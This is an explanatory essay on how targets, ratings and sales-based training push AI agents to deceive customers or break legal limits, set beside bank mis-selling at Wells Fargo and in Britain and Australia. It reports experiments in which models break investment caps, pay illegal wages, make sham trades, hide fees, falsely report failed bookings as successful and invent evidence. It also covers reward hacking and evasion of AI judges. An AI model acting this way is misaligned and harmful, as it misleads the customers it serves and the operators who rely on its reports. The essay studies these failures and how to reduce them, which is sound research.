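A target may do little damage as long as honest work can meet it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested what happens when the target rises beyond what honest work can achieve. Eight models made decisions over 30 periods and could remember the earlier ones. The target rose after every ten periods, while in a matched control it stayed at its first level.

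In one scenario, the agent managed investments under a legal limit on how much it could hold of a single asset. No model broke the limit in the first ten periods. Then the target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and seven of the eight models broke the limit in 90% to 100% of their trades over the next ten periods. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, broke it in 20% of its trades in those periods and in 45% later. No model broke the limit at any time in the control, which differed only in the target, so the target caused the violations.

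Agents followed other rules more often. In a second scenario the agent set wages, and by the last ten periods its cost target implied paying 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages in that phase, at rates from 47% to 100%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. In a third scenario, about an online platform, the rising target did not change the behavior of seven of the eight models.

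The change in the investment scenario was abrupt because the target moved in steps. An operator that keeps raising a resolution target could see a similarly abrupt change. Suppose an agent can settle 82% of contacts. It can meet a target of 80% honestly, but to meet a target of 85% it must close three cases in every hundred without solving them. An operator that checked the results only at 80% would have seen no sign of this problem.

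Ling and colleagues also tested the models on 828 separate cases, some of them close to bank sales. In one type, a client mentions a competitor's higher return, and the agent can either match the figure or give its own product's true record. When the agent had a performance objective and nobody asked it to falsify anything, the models gave false figures in 31% to 71% of the cases in which they acted. In another type, a platform agent designed an offer and decided which fees to disclose, and the models hid fees in 29% to 91%. The models were much better at refusing to recommend products that were too risky for the client, even when risky products counted double towards a target, and seven of the eight never recommended one under these conditions. The cases were not tested without an objective, so they show how often the models misbehaved but not how much the objective contributed.

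*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) looked at fraud between companies. AI agents ran six firms in a simulated coffee trade, including two rival roasters. Eight models took turns running one roaster for 90 simulated days with the aim of maximising profit. The researchers saw no misconduct, and no tested agent sent its rival a message.

The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had earned in that time without a target. An agent would keep its role if it hit the target and be replaced if it missed. GPT-6 Astra, which ran the first roaster in every run, turned to sham trades, in which the two firms would sell each other coffee at a hugely inflated price so that both could record the revenue. Whether this happened depended on the model running the other roaster. The table shows the number of runs, out of three, with such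 a trade. The last two columns come from runs with a profit target of $8,000 instead.

| Model running the rival | Revenue target | Profit target, unsold stock kept at purchase price | Profit target, unsold stock written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target and turned down the proposal on the first day, replying that it did not want to take part "whatever the target".

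In the profit runs, sham trades raised recorded profit when the accounts valued unsold stock at whatever a firm had paid for it. Under a better measure, which wrote the stock down to a market price, the trades were no longer profitable and almost disappeared, although the target and the threat remained. But the pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents then held specialty coffee back from shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the new rule accepted. Wells Fargo's bankers had responded in much the same way to the rule that new accounts must contain money.

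Pursuing the number also took the place of real work. In one run, a roaster refused genuine orders because filling them would have used up the overpriced coffee that supported its recorded profit.

### What takes the place of fear

Employees whom Wells Fargo dismissed for cheating blamed pressure far more often than they mentioned bonuses. The nearest experimental equivalent to that pressure is the threat of replacement in CoffeeBench, but the same message also included the target and a statement that only revenue counted. Nobody can tell from these runs which part of the message mattered, and there were only three runs per pairing.

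Other results suggest that a threat is unnecessary. In the investment scenario, the control agents had the same instructions apart from the rising target, so the target alone was enough. A plausible cause, in place of fear, is the model's training to follow instructions. The target and the rule it conflicts with are both instructions, so the model has to choose between them. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, similarly suggest that models learn both to respect the law and to help the user, and that a signal from the company can lead them to favour helping. Their experiment does not test this mechanism directly, but it shows that punishment can affect a model quite differently from how an employer might expect.

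In one experiment, 12 models each acted as a purchasing assistant that was supposed to keep costs down. A regulation in the assistant's instructions required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions simply stated the requirement, ten models always complied, and the other two complied 96% and 83% of the time.

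The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Breaking the rule also saves $2,400, so if *p* is the chance of a fine, the company gains on average

2,400 − 2,400*p*

which is above zero unless the fine is certain. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Five other models fell by smaller amounts, and five still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they took it as a price.

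A bank clerk may obey a rule out of fear even when the odds favour breaking it, but some of the models in Okamoto's study seem to have treated a weak penalty as a reason to break it. In CoffeeBench, adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud ended the inflated trades. The agents then pursued revenue by legitimate means such as selling below cost, though this is hardly good for the firm. The two findings may be compatible, since Okamoto's instructions spelled out how small the risk was. An operator that wants its agent to follow a rule should probably state the rule and leave out the odds of getting caught.

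The models were also more open than the bankers, who altered records to hide what they had done. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations in the purchasing experiment, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning before recommending that the company ignore it. But this openness was towards the company, and the agents in the refund experiment did not tell customers that they were protecting the company's money.

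### How cheating could spread

At Wells Fargo, managers promoted people with high sales, who then taught their methods to others. What an AI agent is told about others can also affect its behavior. In some versions of the purchasing experiment, Okamoto and colleagues told the model that another agent had been fined or had escaped an audit, or described what other firms were doing. Compliance broke down after both kinds of message. The model only received reports about others, so the experiment does not show cheating spreading from one working agent to another.

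The risk depends on what information the agents share. An agent that starts every conversation afresh cannot copy other agents, but one that reads their case notes might find that another agent put off a customer by inventing a rule, and that the case was then closed with a good score.

### Were the models playing a part?

A sceptic could object that the models were only role-playing. Each was given a role in a fictional company, and the customers and business partners were programs. A model trained on many stories about ruthless sales offices might recognise the scenario and act like the characters in those stories.

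Some of the instructions are easy to read that way. "By any means available" comes close to permission to lie, and the coffee roasters' instructions let them decide entirely for themselves how to reach the target. Even the cases that Ling and colleagues classify as spontaneous can push the agent towards a violation. In one that they print in full, a draft pay plan already sets wages below the legal minimum, and an executive warns that higher pay could freeze some of the vacancies. The small model in their example raised the wage to the minimum anyway. An ordinary instruction to keep refunds low would probably produce fewer lies than the refund experiment did.

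Role-playing does not explain the results well. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 87% of conversations when its instructions told it to, and in 13% when they only gave it a reason to. If it had been playing whatever part the prompt suggested, the gap should have been smaller, though a model that is poor at taking hints would show the same pattern. The investment cases are stronger evidence against role-playing. All eight models refused every time a user openly asked them to exceed the legal limit, but two exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when they merely had a performance objective. A model playing a rogue trader should have complied with the request. In the minimum-wage cases, however, violations were far more common when the user asked for them, so the refusals do not reflect a general rule.

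The objection that the model was only acting matters less to an operator than to someone studying what models are really like. A deployed agent also has a role, a company name and a set of instructions, and a customer who is wrongly refused a refund is harmed just as much either way.

It matters more whether the models knew that nothing was at stake. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, could make an agent behave better in an experiment than at work. It could also make the agent less careful if it concludes that no real person will lose money. Okamoto and colleagues set their purchasing experiment in an ordinary-looking workplace chat to reduce this problem. None of the experiments involved real customers or had human staff handle the same cases, so they cannot show whether AI agents are more or less honest than the people they replace.

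Impossible targets are less artificial than they look. Wells Fargo's own planners expected half of the bank's regions to miss theirs.

### Which models resisted

In the two experiments that gave Claude models a target or a business aim, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 made almost no false claims under the refund incentive, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every sham trade. But Claude Sonnet 5 lied in 37% of conversations when its instructions told it to, so an operator could not rely on it to refuse a dishonest script.

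A model that refuses to lie to customers may still break a spending limit in a handbook, so resistance in one setting is weak evidence of resistance in another. GPT-5.5 never made a false claim in the refund experiment, even when directly instructed to, but when it ran the five service agents, they broke the compensation cap in all six runs. In the 30-period runs, GPT-5.4 never paid an illegal wage, but it exceeded the investment limit in every trade once the target was out of reach.

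Published information does little to help operators choose a model. Okamoto and colleagues found that overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across 12 models, and that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's rate. Newer versions are not reliably safer. Under the same refund incentive, Gemini 3.5 Flash made false claims three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek V4 Pro made them more often than DeepSeek V3.2. Operators that test an agent with a target in place therefore have to repeat the test whenever they change the model.

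## AI agents trained on ratings and sales

An agent trained on customer ratings or sales can learn to mislead customers, even if its instructions never mention a target.

### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, developers train a model on scored practice replies. The score can combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

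Customers cannot rate every practice reply, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that this model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. In the most common version, it gives each reply a score such that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 73% of people prefer the false promise of a refund for the 45-day-old coat to the honest refusal, the reward model will fit their choices by scoring the promise one point higher. That point counts in every later round of training, even though it doesn't reflect whether the refund exists. A developer who uses sales instead can skip the reward model by having the agent write two pitches and training it on the one that sold.

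Most developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, training that reaches its optimum changes the odds of one reply against another as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ *β*)

Suppose the agent can give the coat customer only two replies. The false promise scores 5 and the honest refusal scores 2, the same as on the satisfaction survey. Before training, the agent makes the false promise 2% of the time.

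| Penalty on drift, *β* | False promises after training |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 89% |

Nobody asked the agent to make false promises, but an occasional one before training, perhaps made by mistake, was enough for the scores to reinforce the behaviour. If a kinder refusal earned a 4, the final share of false promises at *β* = 1 would be 5% instead of 29%.

### Cheating without deciding to

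An AI agent can acquire a misleading habit without deciding to mislead, whereas a Wells Fargo banker who moved $100 into an unwanted account and back knew the purpose of the transfer. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying, in which a model knowingly states a falsehood to achieve an aim, from hallucination, in which it produces one unintentionally. One of the paper's examples of lying is an AI salesperson that knows a product's weaknesses and hides them.

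A customer's rating doesn't show whether an agent invented a claim to close the sale or filled a gap with something plausible. In both cases, a customer who is told that a phone case is made of silicone gives the same score, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat the claim. The refund experiment with business aims in the instructions was different, because the researchers first checked that the model knew what the customer was owed.

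### Training on sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to sell electronics. For each of 1,024 product descriptions from Amazon, the model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each chose the pitch they preferred, and the model trained on the majority's choice. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

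They then tested the models on 1,024 other products. Simulated customers compared each trained model's pitches with those of its untrained version, and GPT-4o looked for claims that misrepresented the product.

| Model and training | Comparisons won | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
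| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In the paper, Llama trained on choices alone increased sales by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. When Llama was trained on comments as well, deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. The paper's best-known result, that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from these two versions of the training. "Sales" means comparisons won beyond an even split, since no customer bought anything.

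The rise from 2.28% to 2.60% amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products, which could easily be chance. El and Zou ran the judge three times and got similar results, but that only checks the judge's consistency, and the number of misleading pitches is still small. The fact that the rate rose in all four rows is more persuasive. However, Qwen's misleading pitches increased most in relative terms while its sales barely moved, which is odd if deception is simply a by-product of selling more.

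The change can be gradual. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case made no claim about the material. After training on choices, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After training on comments as well, it described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description did not mention. A customer could not have told from the pitch that this detail was invented, and it probably made the case more appealing.

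Training on profit produced a clearer decline in honesty. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), an AI buyer and an AI seller haggled over ordinary goods such as rice and soap. In each round, both sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price matched or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each had a private price limit. The trained agent's reward was its share of the gap between the two limits, or zero if there was no deal. The reward included no term for honesty or deception.

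GPT-5.2 scored how truthful the agents were about their own price limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness. Training Qwen3 8B as a seller lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72 points, and training it as a buyer lowered the score by 0.35. The trained sellers also raised prices by 35% or 47% of the gap between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay, depending on the training method. If those limits were $1 and $2 for a bag of rice, the larger increase would add 47 cents. With that method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

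The effect also appeared with goods far more expensive than those used in training. A second judge, GLM 5.2, confirmed the fall in honesty, though it often differed from the first judge on what counted as misleading and what counted as lying. The only human check was a review of 20 negotiations by one of the researchers.

A customer-service operator should not read the honesty scores as rates of lying, because the scale gives only 2 out of 4 for hiding one's limits, which is normal in haggling. The judge also saw the prices, which may have affected its scores. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides, an example showed almost the same bland messages as before but much more aggressive offers. That training was also bad for business overall, since the agents closed fewer deals and their combined gains fell by up to 0.14 of the gap.

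### Training to persuade

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest increase in false statements. The study used records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The trained model acted as prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another AI model, to convict. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so an AI judge could check whether the prosecutor had made something up.

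With a juror who started at 10%, training raised the average change from 0.49 to 0.86 for a smaller model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for a larger one with 8 billion. The prosecutor invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 rounds. The number of different misleading or coercive strategies it used per case rose by more than 25%. Fabrication also increased in two settings the model had not trained on, including one where it tried to persuade a buyer to view a house.

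The trained 4-billion-parameter model fabricated evidence in 73% of cases after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against a sceptical one. Training agents on sales may have a similar weakness if a vendor concentrates on the customers who are hardest to win over.

Logical appeals were among the methods associated with a larger change in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation and invented evidence. The reward didn't depend on whether a method was honest, so training could strengthen whichever method was easiest to find.

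Wei and colleagues also took claims the models had fabricated at different stages of training and asked the model whether each was a true fact about the case. Models with more training were worse at spotting the same fabrications, and they did worse still when asked in the middle of a speech as prosecutor. Some of the false claims therefore look like mistakes that training made more common.

However, ignorance does not fully explain this behavior. When the instructions listed the prohibited strategies, the model's written reasoning sometimes showed that it had noticed the prohibition, but it still used those strategies in its speech. After further training, the models could detect fabrications almost perfectly, yet the number of misleading or coercive strategies they used hardly changed. Testing whether an agent can tell true claims from false ones therefore does not show whether it will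 stick to the true ones.

### What reduced the harm

Before training began, the list of prohibited strategies reduced their use by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. Examples from GPT-5.4-mini of persuasion without these strategies reduced it further. But as training on belief alone continued, the models quickly returned to the prohibited strategies.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each prohibited strategy that an AI judge found in a conversation. Completely converting a sceptical juror earned at most 0.9, so using three prohibited strategies cancelled the reward. After 200 rounds with the penalty and the prohibited strategies listed in the instructions, use of those strategies fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. When the models were first trained on the clean examples, the reductions were 72% and 61%.

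The penalty limited how persuasive the models became. Training on belief alone increased the change in the juror's belief by about three-quarters in one model and more than doubled it in the other. With the list and the penalty, the increases were only 27% and 26%. The clean examples restored some of the lost persuasiveness, mainly for the larger model.

Operators have two reasons to be cautious about this improvement. The penalty removed threats and other coercion more effectively than false or distorted claims, which are probably the greater danger in customer service. The same AI model also played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the final result. Some of the improvement may therefore consist of phrasing that the model failed to flag, much as Wells Fargo's bankers learned what the bank's system would count as a funded account.

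### Training on satisfaction

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration that training an agent on user approval can teach it to deceive or manipulate users. They trained Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the agent tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. Within a few rounds, the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

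In a therapy-like setting, the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and treated the others properly, so an audit of average conversations would have found little wrong. The lie about bookings does not depend on a user being vulnerable, because no customer can see the tool.

Williams and colleagues found the behaviour hard to remove. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's results on safety tests but barely changed the behaviour. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though in some settings the model then learned subtler manipulation. When the researchers let the trained model reason before replying, it mostly justified the rewarded behaviour, even though its training had included no such reasoning.

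Later work measured how much such training harms customers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small models to advise simulated shoppers, who could learn about three products only by asking the model. A shopper scored −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. The score for buying a suitable product was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have done scored 0.8.

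As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction climbed steadily, but the shoppers' average score fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the trained adviser claimed that two of the three products had the 8K screen resolution the customer needed, when none did. The trained model also did worse than the original on general truthfulness tests unrelated to shopping. Asking for the rating after the shopper had seen a simulated outcome prevented most of this damage.

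### The GPT-4o update

Feedback from real users has caused trouble too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

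The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward. OpenAI later said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. For example, suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. With 10% of the weight on feedback, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 7.6 to 5.4. The flattering reply scores higher once feedback has more than 37.5% of the weight.

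OpenAI's pre-launch checks failed to stop the flattery. A trial with a small share of users went well, and the standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the figures and launched. One measure in such trials is the rate of thumbs-up, which the update had trained the model to obtain. None of the launch checks tested for flattery. OpenAI has since promised to add such a test and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

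This is the company's own early diagnosis, and it does not isolate the effect of the feedback data. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer information, and OpenAI published no version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the case is weak evidence about false refunds. But unlike the laboratory experiments, it involved a leading model and real users.

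### Why a thumbs-up makes a poor reward

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues trained other models to predict users' reactions, including the thumbs-up. Meta's main reward model had learned from trained annotators, and the predictions agreed well with it about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues concluded that the predictions were unsuitable for direct optimisation.

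One reason is that users often ignored a clarifying question and gave their thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. A support agent trained on it might stop asking which of two orders a customer means and give a full answer about the wrong one.

Users also tended to react at the end of a chat, when people thank each other and say good night. The predictor therefore rewarded flattery, and Nie and colleagues link this to the trouble with GPT-4o. Some kinds of conversation attract more approval than others, so the predictor could also infer the reaction from the topic. It gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages and too little to the reply it was supposed to judge.

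Meta still used the thumbs-up, but only as one of the scores for choosing example replies to train on, which limits how far the model can exploit the predictor's errors. The company had become more cautious because of its twelfth version. On user conversations, the reward model scored that version higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual win rate of 50–65%. On internal conversations the win rate was only 43.7%, and in a live test one of the two measures of engagement fell by 2.9% while the other barely changed. Afterwards the team treated any win rate above 65% as a warning, and engagement rose again in the following versions.

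An operator could borrow that rule and treat a sudden jump in the score an agent trains on as a reason to look for a fault before accepting it as an improvement, especially when a second score moves the other way. But Meta wanted engaging characters and judged success by how much people used them. Its paper shows that thumbs ratings are a flawed guide to the quality of a reply, but Meta did not measure whether training on them makes a model dishonest.

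### Simulated customers as a source of reward

Training on real customers is slow and exposes them to the agent's mistakes, so developers often use AI models to play the customers, which introduces another fault. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service. Verified payments showed that 793 of the parents had bought.

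At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen gave a model the conversation so far and asked it to write the parent's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages by what the parent was doing, such as considering a purchase or resisting it. The results depended on what the agent had just done.

| Agent's last move | Considering, real | Considering, simulated | Resisting, real | Resisting, simulated |
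|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |

The firmest result is the jump from 45% to 75% after a pitch. Simulated customers were also less likely than real ones to resist a push to close the sale, though the evidence for that is weaker. If a developer rewarded an agent whenever the customer started considering a purchase, a pitch would appear to beat a neutral question by about 70 percentage points, whereas the gap with the real parents was about 42.

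The error was concentrated among parents who never bought. Where one of them wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. Chen told the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested. This almost eliminated the average error, but made the simulator too resistant when it played parents who later bought. The instruction made refusals more common without matching them to the parents who actually refused, so a vendor that checked only the average error would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

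Chen did not train an agent on these simulated customers, so their effect on an agent's behaviour is an inference, though a natural one. The study covers one service in one country, where parents may prefer to refuse indirectly, and an AI model did the classifying. Other researchers have also found simulated users too cooperative in English-language customer service.

The bias complicates the sales experiments too. El and Zou checked their simulated customers against people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. But both groups had to choose one of two pitches and could not ignore both and leave. An agent trained on customers who can leave might learn to apply less pressure than the experiments suggest. That would not help a vendor that trains on simulated customers, because its agent will put the same pressure on real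 ones.

Model size is another reason for caution. El and Zou, Miceli-Barone and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues obtained their main results with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. A larger model may have stronger safety training to overcome, or it may be better at finding out what customers reward. Flawed rewards have also affected large models in use, including GPT-4o and Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, but neither OpenAI nor Meta published a count of false statements to customers before and after training.

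## Removing targets and rebalancing scores

A bank whose metrics encourage mis-selling can remove its sales targets, make sales only one part of a balanced scorecard, or set a minimum standard of work, known as a quality gate, that staff must meet to receive rewards. Banks in Britain, the United States and Australia tried all three after 2012, usually more than one at once. They and their regulators documented the new pay schemes in detail, but produced much less evidence on whether staff misled fewer customers afterwards.

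### Removing the sales target

Removing a target means the employer no longer expects a set number of sales and neither rewards nor punishes staff for how many they make. Many banks did only part of this. A bank can stop paying staff for sales but still expect a set number, or it can drop the target and still pay commission.

The FSA had found risky pay features at 20 of the 22 firms it reviewed, and in March 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a follow-up. FCA staff visited all the largest retail banks, and more than 400 other firms described nearly 800 incentive schemes in an online assessment. All the largest banks had replaced or significantly changed their schemes, and three had removed the direct link between pay and sales from some or all of them. Of the 44 schemes at these banks, nine had no such link, and fewer than one in ten of the rest still had a feature that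 the regulator considered high-risk, such as a retrospective accelerator.

Other firms had changed less, and 56% of their schemes had at least one high-risk feature. The FCA estimated that about one in ten firms with sales teams had such features and did not seem to be managing the risk properly. Only 2% of firms with retail sales staff had recently removed the link between sales and pay, though about 40% had no such link.

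These figures describe pay schemes, and outside the largest banks they mostly come from the firms themselves. The FCA did not measure whether customers bought fewer unsuitable products. Its chief executive, Martin Wheatley, wrote that it would take time to see whether consumers benefited or whether other pressures on staff would replace the incentives "to similar effect".

Signs of such pressures soon appeared. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Risks to customers from performance management at firms* (2015) describes a growing number of whistleblower reports during 2014. Some managers demanded new sales figures many times a day, or questioned staff after every conversation that ended without a sale. Others held conference calls on which staff had to "pledge" better results, or let sales figures influence when people could take annual leave. The regulator also warned that a target for the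 number of "customer needs" met could work just like a sales target.

The FCA found no evidence of widespread problems, but this is only mildly reassuring because it had relied on tip-offs, published material and meetings, and had not systematically inspected how firms managed their staff. It concluded that removing individual targets does not reduce the risk of mis-selling if other objectives keep up the pressure. Pressure on middle managers can reach frontline staff who have no targets of their own. The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Guidance consultation 15/1* (2015) raised the same concern about sales incentives, whether implied or stated as hard targets.

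### Wells Fargo without sales goals

Wells Fargo went further than most British banks. Wells Fargo (2016) announced the end of product sales goals in its retail bank, saying it wanted customers to be confident that bankers were focused on their interests. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's new sales goals reward group performance* describes the pay plan that followed in January 2017. Base pay became a larger part of branch employees' income, and the minimum hourly rate rose from $12 to $13.50. Bonuses depended on customer feedback, how much customers used the bank's products, and growth in the number of people who used Wells Fargo as their main bank. Entry-level bankers earned bonuses for their team's results instead of their own. The bank also added central monitoring and mystery shopping, and promised periodic checks for "unintended outcomes". It did not publish the exact metrics.

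Banking Exchange's *New carrots for Wells sales* quotes Wells Fargo executive Mary Mack as saying the bank would look at how much customers chose to transact with it and grow their balances. This is a sensible response to simulated funding, since months of account use are harder to fake.

Two years later, *Wells Fargo Says Its Culture Has Changed. Some Employees Disagree* (Flitter and Cowley, 2019) drew on internal documents and interviews with 17 current and former employees. The version in the Richmond Times-Dispatch, *For Wells Fargo, Culture Change Is A Tough Sell* (2019), reports no evidence that staff were still opening accounts in secret. But some of the pressure to sell had moved to referrals. Managers urged branch staff to send customers to the bank's mortgage and investment salespeople, and some staff could earn a bonus if the referral led to a sale. One former employee in Richmond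 said his managers had criticised him for making too few referrals. A banker in North Carolina was told to make more, although most of his customers were students and retirees with little money.

The bank also kept numerical targets outside its branches. In December 2018, debt collectors in Des Moines each had to handle 30 calls an hour and recover $34,000. In January the targets rose to 33 calls and $40,000, and many collectors missed them. Mortgage processors had earned bonuses for completing 25 applications a month, a threshold that rose to 30 and then 35. The bank attributed the last increase partly to new technology. Two employees in Minnesota said managers sometimes asked them to send customers documents with incorrect interest rates or fees, so that the team could quickly record them as sent, and to send corrected ones later. The bank stopped paying bonuses for mortgage-processing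 goals in January 2019.

Seventeen people are too few to show how common any of this was at a bank with about 260,000 employees, and one of those quoted belonged to a group trying to unionise the workforce. Mack said the pressure had gone and that none of the Des Moines collectors had lost their jobs in 2018 for missing the goals. The chief executive, Tim Sloan, told Congress that employees could see the culture improving, according to American Banker's *Sloan on the defensive (again) about Wells Fargo's sales tactics* (2019). Both sides may have been partly right, since employees seem to have stopped opening secret accounts, but the reported rule-breaking in mortgage processing occurred where staff still had a target to meet.

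The bank's later record provides little information about its sales practices. In February 2018, a Federal Reserve order barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted this asset cap in June 2025, after the bank improved its governance and risk management and outside reviewers assessed the changes. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve ended the rest of the order. By then the scandal had cost the bank more than $5 billion in penalties, including payments to customers, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

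The end of the order shows that the regulator was satisfied with the bank's controls, but it does not measure mis-selling. In a June 2025 letter, House Financial Services Committee Democrats argued that the Federal Reserve should break up the bank, citing problems such as fraud on the payment service Zelle, but their case does not settle the matter either. Wells Fargo changed its targets, pay, monitoring and leadership at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much removing the targets achieved by itself.

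### Australia's limits on sales pay

Australian banks made a more coordinated attempt. The *Retail Banking Remuneration Review Report* (Sedgwick, 2017), commissioned by the Australian Banking Association and completed in April 2017, covered sales commissions and other product-based pay. Sedgwick did not find enough evidence of systemic risk to justify banning all product-based payments. He recommended that banks stop basing anyone's incentives directly or solely on sales, limit financial measures to a third of a scorecard, and reduce the largest bonuses. Banks had until their 2020 performance year to comply. A royal commission on misconduct in the industry later urged them to adopt the recommendations in full.

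*Retail Banking Remuneration Review Final Report* (Sedgwick, 2021) drew on questionnaire responses and more than 600 documents from 17 banks, and on a survey answered by about 13,760 employees, 37% of those eligible. By then few banks linked pay to sales, most of those that did linked it indirectly, and accelerators tied to sales had gone. In 2017 some home lenders had received bonuses of almost six times their fixed pay, but by 2021 nearly all banks limited bonuses to half of fixed pay or less.

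Sedgwick concluded that the risk of mis-selling had fallen substantially. He is probably right, but he inferred this from the banks' policies and from what employees thought of their workplace. He assumed the banks' information was accurate, and he did not count unsuitable sales before and after the reforms. He acknowledged that the industry had made limited progress in measuring how customers fared.

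The survey suggests that some of the old pressure remained. Only one bank told Sedgwick it still used leaderboards, which rank staff or teams by results. Yet at every bank, at least 15% of employees said their workplace had one or that they knew who the best and worst sellers were. Seven banks had referral targets for some roles, and 37% of employees thought their manager judged referrals largely by whether they led to sales, while about a third disagreed. But rankings do not necessarily make a bank sales-driven. At two banks, many employees reported leaderboards but still rated their employer relatively highly for its focus on customers.

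Smaller bonuses may also matter less than they appear to. Employees told Sedgwick in 2017 that sales influenced whether they kept their jobs or won promotion, and that this gave them a stronger incentive to mis-sell than the small bonuses most of them could earn. Dismissed Wells Fargo employees said much the same.

Pressure to sell could also return from outside the bank's branches. Independent mortgage brokers still earned commission on the value of the loans they arranged, because government policy favoured it. Some bank lenders left when their pay changed. Sedgwick warned that a bank trying to gain market share might rely more heavily on brokers. Almost all the banks also judged their executives partly on mortgage growth relative to the market. They cannot all beat the market, so executives who fall behind have a reason to push frontline staff for sales.

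### How a removed target can return to an AI agent

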